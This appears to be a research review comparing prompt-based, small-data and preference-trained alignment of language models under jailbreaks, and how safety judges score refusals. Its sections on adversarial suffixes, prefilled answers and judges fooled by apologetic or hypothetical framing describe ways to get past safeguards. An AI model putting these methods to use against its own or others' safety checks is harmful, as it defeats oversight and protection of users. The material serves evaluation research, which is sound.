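# How well models aligned by prompting or by small datasets resist jailbreaks

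## Three ways to align a base model, and what a jailbreak tests

A large language model reads and writes text as tokens, which include common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. Llama 2, a family of open models that Meta released in July 2023, has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. Given any stretch of text, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A decoding procedure then picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. Pretraining sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, so that these probabilities fit a very large body of existing writing. Touvron, Martin and colleagues report in *Llama 2* (2023) that they pretrained the models on 2 trillion tokens.

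Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. It answers a question only to the extent that an answer is a likely continuation, and on the web a question is often followed by something else, such as the next question in a list. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) describes base models that repeat the user's question, invent further ones, add background, or answer incoherently. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2025) shows five replies from one base model to a question about cold medicine. Some give sound advice, but one is a fragment of machine-readable data with drug names and doses. The model has the knowledge, but users cannot rely on it to answer in a usable form or to refuse harmful requests.

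Alignment here means turning a base model into an assistant that helps with ordinary requests and declines harmful ones. A jailbreak is a manipulation that gets an aligned model to give the harmful answer anyway. Developers can align a model with a page or two of prompt text or with more than a million human judgments. On ordinary harmful requests, models aligned with much less material can look nearly as safe as one aligned with all those judgments. Jailbreaks test whether they remain nearly as safe when someone is deliberately trying to get harmful answers.

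Most of the controlled evidence comes from open models of 2023 and 2024 with about 7 billion parameters. Comparing a base model with its aligned version requires access to both, preferably with their token probabilities, and developers seldom publish the base versions of their strongest systems. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) studied 13 open models of 2 to 13 billion parameters and left proprietary ones to an appendix, since a company may have patched its model or put filters around it without telling anyone. Jailbreak success rates from models this small are poor estimates for today's largest ones.

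### A prompt, a thousand examples, a million comparisons

In-context alignment needs the fewest resources of the three methods and leaves the model's weights unchanged. An operator puts a fixed text in front of every user request, and the base model continues from there. If the text reads like a transcript of a helpful assistant, the most likely continuation is another helpful answer. The best-known prompt of this kind is URIAL (untuned LLMs with restyled in-context alignment), which Lin and colleagues introduced. It opens with a system message, adapted from the one for Llama-2-Chat, that describes a helpful, polite, honest and harmless assistant that may decline controversial topics. Three example exchanges follow. Lin and colleagues rewrote the answers to resemble ChatGPT's, with an engaging restatement of the question, a numbered list where one fits, and a short summary. One of the three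 requests is morally objectionable. In that exchange, the assistant consoles the user, points out the ethical problem and suggests something constructive instead of bluntly refusing.

The whole prompt is 1,011 tokens, or 671 words. A longer version of about 2,000 tokens has eight examples, and one of the added examples is about safety. Because the text never changes, the operator can compute the model's internal state for it once and reuse it. The Allen Institute for AI also recommends using URIAL to check a base model during pretraining, when repeated fine-tuning would be too expensive.

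Small-data fine-tuning does change the weights. In supervised fine-tuning, a developer gives the model a prompt with a good answer and adjusts the weights to make that answer's tokens more probable. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model this way on 1,000 examples. They took 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. The examples total about 750,000 tokens, roughly one for every two million of the 1.4 trillion tokens used to pretrain the model. Only 13 of the prompts contain anything toxic or malicious, and the researchers answered these with a partial or full refusal and an explanation.

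Preference training is the standard industrial method, and Llama-2-Chat is its best-documented early case. Meta's team began with supervised fine-tuning as well, on 27,540 examples. They had found, much as Zhou and colleagues did, that a modest number of careful examples did better than millions of mediocre ones. Then came RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback. An annotator writes a prompt, sees two answers from the model and marks the better one. These comparisons train a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a numerical score. For a prompt x with a chosen answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r, the reward model r learns by minimising

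loss = −log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) ),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the chosen answer's score rises above that of the rejected one. The language model now writes answers of its own, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. Meta repeated the cycle through five versions, with fresh comparisons as the model changed. Its annotators supplied 1,418,091 comparisons, and public datasets brought the total to 2.9 million. (Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is a later alternative that learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model.)

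For safety, annotators wrote prompts that they thought would draw out an unsafe answer, using tricks such as role play, false premises and misspelling, and a separate reward model learned to score safety alone. In 35% of the safety comparisons both answers were unsafe, so the tricks evidently worked at first. Touvron and colleagues switched from supervised safety examples to RLHF after only a few thousand, because the model quickly learned the style of a safe answer and often wrote more detailed ones than the annotators did. They used about 100,000 safety samples in total in the RLHF stage. They also write that RLHF "may" make a model more robust to jailbreaks, which they expected from earlier work but did not measure.

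LIMA and Llama-2-Chat differ in their training methods as well as in the number of safety examples they used, which was thirteen for LIMA and about 100,000 for Llama-2-Chat. LIMA was trained only on good answers. Llama-2-Chat also learned from human judgments of its own bad answers and from prompts that people wrote to make it misbehave. So if Llama-2-Chat resists jailbreaks better than a model like LIMA, we can't tell from that alone whether the preference method, the amount of safety data or the adversarial prompts made the difference.

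### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues trained LIMA to test the superficial alignment hypothesis, their claim that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, the pretraining data contain many ways of writing, and alignment selects one. They inferred that a rather small set of examples should be enough to align a model. Their main evidence was a human preference study on 300 prompts, in which LIMA's answer was as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases and that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%.

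URIAL seemed to strengthen the case because it involves no training. Training on a thousand examples might still teach a model something new, but a 671-word prompt can hardly contain the knowledge that an assistant needs, so if the base model performs well with it, the ability must have been in the weights already. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 and ChatGPT grade answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including safety. Llama-2-7B averaged 2.90 with a bare template, 3.18 with a few plainly written examples and 4.33 with URIAL, while Llama-2-7B-Chat averaged 4.47. Two stronger base models scored higher with URIAL than their official aligned versions did, by 4.63 to 4.44 for Mistral-7B and 4.74 to 4.67 for Llama-2-70B. The jump from plain examples to URIAL's suggests that style accounts for much of the improvement, though URIAL also adds a system message. Lin and colleagues also compared base and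 aligned models token by token and found that both usually rank the same next token as most likely.

Later work has mostly extended this result. *RIDE* (2025) introduced a more systematic way to select URIAL-style examples, and in its experiments base Mistral-7B again outscored its fine-tuned counterpart. Lake and colleagues gave base models better-chosen examples plus hints about the content of the answer, and got replies as similar to an aligned model's as aligned models' replies are to each other. The URIAL prompt alone was less effective. It raised Llama-2-7B's helpfulness on controversial yes-or-no questions from 2.21 to 4.00 on the same five-point scale, while the Chat version reached 4.78. Lake and colleagues did not measure safety.

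The hypothesis has a weakness that its supporters concede, which is that nobody had said precisely what counts as "knowledge" or "format". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, note that critics used the looseness to argue the opposite case: on many tasks performance keeps improving with a good deal of further training, which it should not do if the capability were already in place. Their remedy is to measure how much information one must add to a model. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

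C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that, with access to θ, scores at least δ on T.

A prompt, a small dataset and a small change to the weights all count as programs for adapting a model, so their lengths can be compared in bits. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that, given a pretrained model, many difficult tasks need only a short program. In tests on mathematics, translation and instruction following, 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some tasks. Getting the most out of a model that had only been pretrained typically took megabytes to gigabytes, and post-training cut that by several orders of magnitude. On this measure, alignment is superficial in that the performance was already within reach, but substantial in that it makes the performance far easier to reach.

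### Why safety is a hard case

In that definition the score is an average over a fixed distribution of inputs. An average is a sensible measure of helpfulness but a poor measure of safety under attack, because the attacker chooses the input. A model that declines 95 out of 100 harmful requests has a good average, but an attacker needs to find only one of the other five. Touvron and colleagues make a similar point about training when they call safety a long-tail problem, meaning that the difficulty comes from a small number of very specific cases. There may well be short prompts that give a base model a good average refusal rate but none that give it a good worst case.

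Models seem to learn the manner of refusing easily. In the experiments of *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024), models trained only on answers, without the instructions, still followed instructions and declined unsafe requests. Placing the answers in the prompt instead had a similar effect. Some of this behaviour may predate alignment. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives refusal rates on harmful requests of 48% for base models and 90% for chat models. However, some of these base models may already have trained on instruction data. A commenter on the post pointed out that Qwen2's developers had included such data in its pretraining, and suspected the same of Qwen 1.5, one of the models in the post. The post reports contrary evidence for LLaMA 1 7B, whose pretraining data predate ChatGPT.

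A model that learns to refuse from little training may not keep refusing under attack. Even without an attack, LIMA answered 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts safely but did worse where the malicious intent was implicit. Meade and colleagues found that models aligned by supervised fine-tuning alone could refuse plain requests but still comply when given adversarial strings that preference-trained models mostly resisted. This is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning alone teaches the same thing as preference training. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that robust refusal is also a format, that LIMA's 13 safety examples were never designed to teach it, and that a better-chosen thousand examples might.

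Large-scale safety training may also be superficial. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that it changes a model's output probabilities mainly at the first few tokens of the answer, which they call shallow safety alignment. According to a survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), training after pretraining seems to alter refusals more readily than broader knowledge in selected models, but nobody has shown that it affects only style. This matters in practice because, as *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) points out, belief in superficial alignment has encouraged the view that developers can align models cheaply and perhaps do without human feedback.

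### Three test conditions

Researchers can put a harmful request to a model in three ways, and each assumes a different kind of opponent.

A **plain harmful request** is a harmful request worded as an ordinary person might type it, with no attempt at disguise. Qi and colleagues call the share of such requests that get a harmful answer the harmfulness rate. They use the term attack success rate (ASR) only for the share when an attack is applied.

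With an **adversarial prompt**, the attacker changes what the model reads before it starts to answer. Some of these prompts can be written by hand, such as a role play wrapped around the request. Others include an adversarial suffix, a string that an automated search finds and the attacker appends to the request. The string is usually nonsensical to people. The search that Meade and colleagues studied follows the model's gradients (the directions in which small changes would make a compliant answer more likely), so it requires the model's weights. An attacker without the weights can run a search that relies only on queries, or reuse a string that worked on another model, though such strings transfer unreliably.

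With a **prefilled answer**, the attacker leaves the request unchanged and writes the first tokens of the reply. The model computes each token from all the text before it, so it continues from this opening as it would from its own. The attack requires control of decoding, which anyone who runs an open model has and which some commercial services have partly offered to their customers. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* presents prefilling as a way to enforce output formats or keep a character consistent. Claude 4.6 and later models no longer accept prefilled answers, according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a software vendor's release note. The weakness is not confined to the small models of 2023, since Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, still found it across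 32 open models of 3 to 235 billion parameters.

Prefilling, the third condition, is a meaningful test of in-context alignment such as URIAL only where an operator keeps the prompt in place and lets the caller supply the opening of the reply. A person with full control over the base model has no reason to prefill its answers, because he can remove the alignment by deleting the prompt. A fine-tuned or preference-trained model carries its alignment in the weights, so removing it takes further training or some other change to the model itself.

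## How refusal and harmfulness are scored

A model may refuse a harmful request, give the harmful answer, or do neither, for example by repeating the question or writing something incoherent. The refusal rate and the harmfulness rate therefore may not add up to 100%. Researchers sometimes measure one and infer the other, which works reasonably well for a well-trained assistant but badly for a base model, because many of a base model's answers are neither refusals nor harmful.

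*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Five of the papers developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the decision to whatever tool or person labeled the answers.

Wan and colleagues tested how much the evaluator matters by running eight automatic evaluators, six of which appear here, on the same answers. They collected the answers by putting 520 harmful requests to each of two of Meta's preference-trained models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and attacking both with a short run of GCG, a gradient-guided search for adversarial suffixes. One researcher labelled all 1,040 answers by hand and found 48 harmful ones.

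| Evaluator | Harmful answers missed (of 48) | Other answers flagged (of 992) | ASR, Llama-2-7B-Chat | ASR, Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | – | – | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| Refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 6.7% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4o, harm score from 1 to 5 | 16 | 16 | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no with stated criteria | 9 | 8 | 4.4% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 6.7% | 5.8% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 4.4% | 1.9% |
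| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 3.5% | 7.7% |

### What each instrument counts as safe

The simplest scoring method is to search each answer for refusal phrases such as "I cannot" or "I apologize". An answer that contains a listed phrase counts as a refusal, and any other answer counts as a successful attack, even if it is nonsense or a refusal in unusual words. Phrase matching therefore tends to overstate harm. It can also understate harm, because a harmful answer may well contain a listed phrase. The list that Wan and colleagues used has 37 entries, including common phrases such as "never" and "is not".

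A judge model can give a graded score instead. For URIAL's safety results, Lin and colleagues had ChatGPT rate answers to 200 malicious requests from 1 to 5, with 5 the safest. A scale allows partial credit for a hedged answer, but the average hides the distribution of scores. An average of 4.5 over 200 answers could come from 100 fives and 100 fours, or from 175 fives and 25 entirely harmful answers scored 1. Lin and colleagues checked their GPT-based verdicts against human judgments and found 87.8% agreement in pairwise comparisons, but they reported that figure for the verdicts overall, not for safety.

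Turning such scores into a success rate also requires a cutoff. The first GPT-4o judge in the table rates harm, with 5 as the most harmful score. Its scores gave an ASR of 4.6% when every score of 3 or higher counted as a success, but 1.3% when only a 5 counted, as in some published work.

Harmfulness classifiers are models trained specifically to label text. Meta's Llama Guard takes in the request and the answer, and labels the answer unsafe if the text itself is hazardous. The HarmBench classifier, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model released with the benchmark of the same name, is narrower and counts an answer as harmful only if it is an unambiguous instance of what was requested. This difference shows in the table, where Llama Guard 3 rarely misses a harmful answer but flags more harmless ones than the HarmBench classifier, which misses more harmful answers. OpenAI's Moderation tool scores the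 answer without seeing the request. It has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its 35 misses were answers to misinformation requests.

These leanings can vary with the answers being scored. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four of the classifiers on 100 answers from another benchmark, half of them harmful. The HarmBench classifier missed 12% of the harmful answers and flagged 22% of the safe ones, so it tended to over-count harmful answers. Llama Guard 3 missed 4% and flagged 12%. ShieldGemma, Google's classifier, missed half of the harmful answers.

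Human labels are the reference for all of this scoring, and they also depend on how harm is defined. The annotator in Wan and colleagues' study weighed the severity of the request. For weapons or hacking, an answer counted as harmful if it offered steps towards the goal, even if they would not fully work. Fake news had to be capable of doing harm, so an obvious joke did not count. An answer that agreed to explain bomb-making but then gave a recipe for sauce counted as a failed attack. These rules are sensible, but they reflect one person's judgment, and the researchers note that an annotator often cannot tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country is false.

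### Opposite rankings from the same answers

Human labelers marked 22 answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat and 26 from Llama-3-8B-Instruct as harmful, a difference that chance easily explains. Llama-3 looks safer than Llama-2 under the HarmBench classifier (1.9% versus 4.4% harmful) but more dangerous under OpenAI Moderation (7.7% versus 3.5%).

Both gaps have identifiable causes. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama-3's 26 harmful answers, and 14 of those 16 were responses to misinformation requests, such as fake news or fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama-3 answers that the annotator had not labelled harmful, and 32 of them contained a refusal phrase. Most of these were refusals to help with bombs or other weapons, which the tool apparently flagged because they named what they were refusing. Only the Moderation gap remains statistically significant after correcting for multiple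 comparisons. A paper that used only one of the two tools would probably not have made that correction, and could have published either ranking depending on which tool it used.

Large differences are much more stable across evaluators. Wan and colleagues also tested the same models after modifying their internals to disable refusal. On all eight evaluators, this was more effective than the suffixes, by 58 to 91 percentage points. So the choice of evaluator could explain a gap of two or three points between a model aligned by prompting or a small dataset and one aligned more extensively, but almost certainly not a gap of fifty points.

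### How accurate are the judges?

Raw agreement with people is a poor guide when harmful answers are rare. OpenAI Moderation disagreed with the annotator on 80 of the 1,040 answers, so it agreed on 92%, which sounds excellent. A program that labelled every answer safe would have agreed on 95%. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each party uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. On this measure OpenAI Moderation scored 0.21, the HarmBench classifier 0.65, and the GPT-4o judge with stated criteria 0.81, the best of the eight.

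Published audits differ widely on how accurate judges are. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) compared Llama Guard 3 with a human consensus on 97 answers and found 94.8% agreement and a kappa of 0.90. In all five disagreements, Llama Guard 3 labeled a safe answer harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four judges, including Llama Guard 3, on four open models' answers to plain and adversarial requests. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges were only slightly more accurate than the 50% expected from guessing.

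The two results are compatible, because the second audit used much harder material. Its 6,642 human labels cover only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. That filter removed nearly all the plain refusals, which any judge gets right and which make up most of an ordinary test set. In Wan and colleagues' data, all eight evaluators passed the same 918 answers, and all their disagreements were among 112 others. The coin-flip result describes performance on doubtful answers like those, not the error rate on a whole benchmark.

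Doubtful answers matter most when an attacker can try many times. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers and an attack makes 100 attempts at each request, with success declared as soon as one attempt is flagged. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A model that never gave a harmful answer would then appear to fail on most requests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes a correction:

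corrected ASR = reported ASR × precision,

where precision is the share of flagged answers that people also consider harmful. In one of its comparisons, an attack that samples many variants of each request went from the highest reported success rate to the lowest corrected one. The correction handles false alarms only, so it does nothing for harmful answers that the judge missed.

Adding more judges has limited benefit because judges can share the same blind spots. *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025) reports that GPT-4o agreed well with two safety classifiers, with kappas of 0.77 and 0.86. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that its judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong on some types of request.

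### How style enters the score

The manner of an answer likely biases judge models. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 judge models to compare an answer with a copy that began with an apology. The correct verdict is a tie, since the texts are otherwise identical. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic copy almost every time, with a net win rate of 97%, while Command R preferred the original by a net 49%. The effect was smaller but still substantial in a more realistic test, in which the judges compared answers from two different models. Adding the apology to one model's answers moved its win rate by 10 to 15 points for five of the judges.

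The judges that agreed best with people were not always the ones that resisted this. As Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant explain, if 80% of the safe answers in a validation set contained an apology, a judge that had only learned to detect apologies would agree with the human labels most of the time.

Most safety rates come from judges that label one answer at a time. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested such judges by adding fixed text before or after 300 harmful answers and 300 refusals, without changing the answers themselves. Putting a token refusal and some hypothetical framing before a harmful answer changed 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe". An educational justification did the same to 12.3% of Llama Guard 4's. The token refusal changed only 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's, and no addition changed more than 1.2% of the verdicts from OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b.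 A short compliant-sounding sentence placed before each refusal made a phrase matcher mark as unsafe all 287 refusals it had originally labelled correctly.

Additions that changed the tone without asserting anything new had much less effect, altering about 2% of verdicts from the two most susceptible judges. When Zhou, Ye and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to ignore tone and framing and grade only actionable harmful content, the 19.9% fell to 1.7%. Grading instructions can therefore reduce the problem considerably, but researchers have to test for it first.

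Style can also mislead a judge by accident. Eiras and colleagues had a language model rewrite their test answers as stories, and a human annotator confirmed that the rewriting had not changed which ones were harmful. But the HarmBench classifier's miss rate rose from 12% to 36%, meaning it missed 12 more of the 50 harmful answers. Rewriting the answers as bullet points slightly improved the accuracy of all four classifiers.

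Such errors can distort rankings because models write in different styles and so are not affected equally. The 19.9% rate in *Style Over Substance* is an average across four models. The rate was 39% for Vicuna-13B's answers, 26% for Llama-2-7B's and 8% for those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The three alignment methods also produce different styles of refusal. Lin and colleagues found that words like "sorry" and "cannot" are among the tokens that alignment training promotes most. A base model that imitates the consolation and disclaimers in URIAL's safety example may refuse without using any phrase on the list of refusal phrases, or may surround a harmful answer with disclaimers that a judge mistakes for caution. An evaluator that responds to style can therefore favour one alignment method over another even if they are equally safe.

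*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* cites the judges' reliance on style as evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis. This evidence is indirect at best, because learning to label answers is a different task from learning to refuse.

### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models each respond to the same 100 harmful requests. Model A often declines in its own words and mentions the danger, much as URIAL's example does. Model B has learned to open with an apology, as a refusal would, but sometimes goes on to comply.

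| Type of answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Declines with a stock phrase | 60 | 70 |
| Declines in other words and names the danger | 30 | 0 |
| Apologises, then gives the harmful content | 0 | 15 |
| Gives the harmful content directly | 10 | 15 |

Phrase matching counts every answer without a stock refusal phrase as harmful. It rates 40% of model A's answers as harmful, because it counts 30 harmless answers along with the 10 harmful ones. It rates only 15% of model B's answers as harmful, because it counts 15 harmful answers that contain an apology as refusals. A harmfulness judge that labels every answer correctly gives 10% for A and 30% for B, which reverses the ranking.

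Suppose the judge is sensitive to style. It flags 10 of A's 30 unconventional refusals because they mention something dangerous, and it passes 12 of B's 15 apologetic answers. A's rate becomes 20% and B's 18%, so B again appears safer. Replacing a phrase list with a harmfulness judge improves scoring only if the judge has been checked on answers like the ones it will label.

### Why weak models can look safe

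Another error is to count an answer as a refusal when it is neither a refusal nor harmful. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 harmful requests in Hausa, a West African language. The model's developers had aligned it, but it had received no additional Hausa training. Its refusal rate was 100%. However, the judge, Google's Gemini, rated 96.2% of those refusals as low in linguistic quality and 0.4% as high. When the researchers read the outputs, they found that the model often failed to engage with the request at all.

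The refusal rate was this high partly because Lemofouet and colleagues had Gemini label each reply to a harmful request as either "safe" or "unsafe", and a garbled reply is safe in the sense that nobody can use it. The tested model wrote Hausa too poorly to give harmful help, and it was also of little use for harmless requests, with a helpfulness score of 0.256 out of 1.

The researchers then produced four more versions through supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and all four had a refusal rate of 100%, like the original model. The measure could not distinguish between the five models, although they differed a great deal in other respects. The version fine-tuned on 3,000 examples refused 40.5% of harmless requests, compared with 9.6% for the original model. Gemini made all these judgements, so the doubts about judges described above also apply to the quality ratings, but the contrast with the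 perfect refusal rate is too large to depend on fine distinctions.

A low harmfulness rate is evidence of alignment only if the model can competently answer comparable harmless requests. If a base model responds to a harmful request by inventing three more questions, a harmfulness classifier will correctly score the response as harmless. With a better prompt, the same model may give a coherent answer, which could be a refusal or the harmful content.

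### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison of in-context alignment, small-data fine-tuning and preference training should start all three from the same base model. Otherwise, differences from pretraining, including in basic competence, will look like differences between alignment methods.

The requests should also be the same, down to their wording. *When Style Breaks Safety* rewrote 50 harmful requests in six styles without changing their intent, and each style raised the attack success rate across 36 models. The models themselves behaved differently, so the increase would appear even with a perfect judge. The mix of topics also matters, since the evaluators in Wan and colleagues' study differed so much on misinformation.

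One judge should score all the answers, using the same instructions and cutoff, and people should check a sample of its scores for each alignment method separately. A check on pooled answers could miss that the judge is accurate on Llama-2-Chat's refusals but poor on URIAL's.

Answer length can affect harmfulness scores but is easy to overlook. In Lin and colleagues' evaluation, Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers averaged 247 words, and those of base Llama-2-7B with URIAL averaged 200. Many test set-ups cut answers off at a fixed length, and about 60% of the answers in *Style Over Substance* end in mid-sentence for this reason. If one model opens with a hundred words of disclaimers and another starts on the harmful content immediately, a short limit may remove the harmful part of only the first model's answer. Length can also affect the judge directly. When Eiras and colleagues appended increasingly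 long harmless text to harmful answers, the HarmBench classifier's miss rate rose from 12% to 94%.

Finally, the comparison should include harmless requests, some of which sound dangerous, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on harmful requests but is useless. A test with only harmful requests would miss refusals like the one Lin and colleagues report, in which Llama-2-70B-Chat declined to suggest a plot twist for a murder mystery.

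## Safety on plain harmful requests

On harmful requests made without a jailbreak, the best prompting and small-dataset methods score close to preference training, while the worst produces a model that answers most of the requests. Cost explains little of this variation, which is better predicted by how clearly the prompt or training data demonstrates a refusal.

### URIAL beside the official versions

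Lin and colleagues evaluated URIAL on just-eval-instruct, a set of 1,000 requests that they assembled from existing collections. Half of its 200 safety requests come from an Anthropic dataset in which hired workers tried to draw harmful answers out of a model. The other half are the 100 requests of MaliciousInstruct, which covers ten kinds of bad intent, including theft, tax fraud and hacking. ChatGPT gave these average safety scores, with 5 the safest (a dash marks a combination without a reported score):

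| Base model | Bare template | URIAL, 3 examples | URIAL, 8 examples | Official tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.57 | 4.29 | 4.97 | 5.00 (preference-trained) |
| Mistral-7B | – | 4.92 | 5.00 | 4.75 (supervised fine-tuning) |
| Llama-2-70B | 1.50 | 4.96 | – | 5.00 (preference-trained) |

On safety, URIAL beat only Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had supervised fine-tuning alone. It did not beat either of the preference-trained models, though the difference at 70 billion parameters was tiny. Small differences near the top of this scale deserve little weight, since the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 4.74, below base Mistral-7B with URIAL.

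The difference for Llama-2-7B is larger than it looks. An average of 4.29 over 200 answers is 142 points short of the maximum total, so as many as 35 answers could have received the worst possible score. The average for Llama-2-7B-Chat is too high for any answer to have received that score.

Going from three examples to eight nearly closed the gap for Llama-2-7B. Only one of the five added examples concerns safety, so one more demonstration of refusal may account for most of the improvement. The model's scores on the other five qualities all fell, with helpfulness dropping from 4.22 to 4.08.

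Lin and colleagues also tested the largest model, Llama-2-70B, without an example of a refusal. Its prompt contained a single example, a harmless exchange about renewable energy, and only the system message mentioned declining anything. The model scored 4.88 for safety.

### How much one refusal contributes

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, divided the URIAL prompt into three parts: the labels that separate queries from answers, the system message, and the examples. They tested base Llama 2 models with different combinations of these parts on 100 of the safety requests, and GPT-4o scored the responses.

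| Contents of the prompt, besides the request | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.12 | 2.28 | 2.16 |
| Labels | 1.47 | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| Labels and system message | 3.19 | 3.78 | 4.43 |
| Examples | 4.17 | 4.70 | 4.99 |
| Labels and examples | 4.75 | 4.81 | 4.97 |
| Labels, system message and examples | 4.97 | 4.95 | 5.00 |

The examples contribute most to safety. Adding the system message to a prompt with examples always made the 7B and 13B models safer but less helpful, while the 70B model improved slightly on both measures.

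Llama-2-7B scored 4.97 with the full prompt here but only 4.29 in Lin and colleagues' test. The two studies used different judges and numbers of requests, and one of the three examples also differed. Safety scores are hard to compare across papers when two tests of nominally the same method can differ by about 0.7 points.

Huang and colleagues then kept the three example requests but replaced the answers with ones written by GPT-4. The safety score fell from 4.97 to 3.50 for the 7B model and from 4.95 to 3.84 for the 13B model, but only from 5.00 to 4.92 for the 70B model.

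Huang and colleagues traced the drop to the one safety example. Both versions of the answer sympathise with the user and suggest better ways to handle the situation, but URIAL's also includes a sentence declining the request, while GPT-4's discourages the idea without refusing. When the researchers inserted that sentence into GPT-4's answer, the 7B model's score recovered to 3.88 and the 13B model's to 4.36. The sentence therefore accounts for about a quarter of the loss in the smaller model and nearly half in the larger one. The rest must come from other differences between the two sets of answers, such as length.

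In their breakdown of the scores with GPT-4's examples, 32 of the 7B model's 100 answers scored 1 (clearly unsafe), six scored 2, four scored 4 and 58 scored 5 (entirely safe). If Lin and colleagues' scores were also mostly 1s and 5s, Llama-2-7B's average of 4.29 would mean that about 18% of its answers were clearly unsafe, compared with none from the Chat version.

*RIDE* reached a compatible result. Its measure, called value impact, is the average change in a score when one example c goes into the prompt:

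value impact of c = (1/|Q|) Σ [ v(o_c) − v(o) ],

where the sum runs over a set of queries Q, o is the base model's answer without the example, o_c is its answer with the example, and v is a judge's score on one quality, such as safety. The researchers took the 20 examples with the highest impact from a dataset for testing refusals. As they stood, these examples raised safety by 1.93 points on average.

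GPT-4o then rewrote the answers in several styles. Refusing first and then offering useful information increased the gain to 2.19 points. The gain fell to 0.29 with a friendlier, more human tone, to 0.11 with longer answers, and to 0.04 with a structure of introduction, steps and summary. Presumably these three styles weakened or obscured the refusal. Twenty examples about ordinary factual questions had almost no effect on safety in any style.

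This complicates the claim that alignment is mostly a matter of style. Features such as numbered lists and warm openings make URIAL's answers pleasant to read but contribute little to safety. Smaller models apparently need to see the assistant refuse. Still, one sentence contains very little information. Defenders of the superficial alignment hypothesis can fairly argue that it could only have such an effect if the base model already knew which requests are harmful, and the evidence on plain requests supports this argument.

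Lin and colleagues found the method robust to the choice of examples. Mistral-7B scored 4.93 for safety with a different set of three examples and 4.92 with the usual set. But they tested this only on a strong base model, and the effect Huang and colleagues found was largest in the weakest model.

### LIMA's thirteen refusals

The 65-billion-parameter LIMA responded safely to 80% of the 30 prompts that Zhou and colleagues used, but to only six of the ten that had malicious intent. It must therefore have responded safely to 18 of the other 20, or 90%. The overall figure mostly reflects delicate requests, such as one for a celebrity's address, and is a weaker measure of safety on openly harmful ones. One of the unsafe answers helped a user who wanted to drug a neighbour's dog to stop it barking.

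Meade and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on the same data and got a much worse result. On five sets of harmful requests, its harmfulness rates were:

| Request set | Lima-7B, harmful answers |
|---|---|
| AdvBench (harmful instructions of many kinds) | 76.00% |
| I-CoNa (hate speech) | 74.16% |
| I-Controversial (contentious topics) | 65.00% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 65.00% |
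| Q-Harm (questions from an Anthropic dataset) | 36.00% |
| Average of the five | 63.23% |

Meade and colleagues concluded that LIMA's data did little to improve safety and left the model out of their main comparison. The lower rate on Q-Harm probably makes the model look somewhat safer than it is, because a few of the questions there are harmless, such as one asking which country the Dutch live in.

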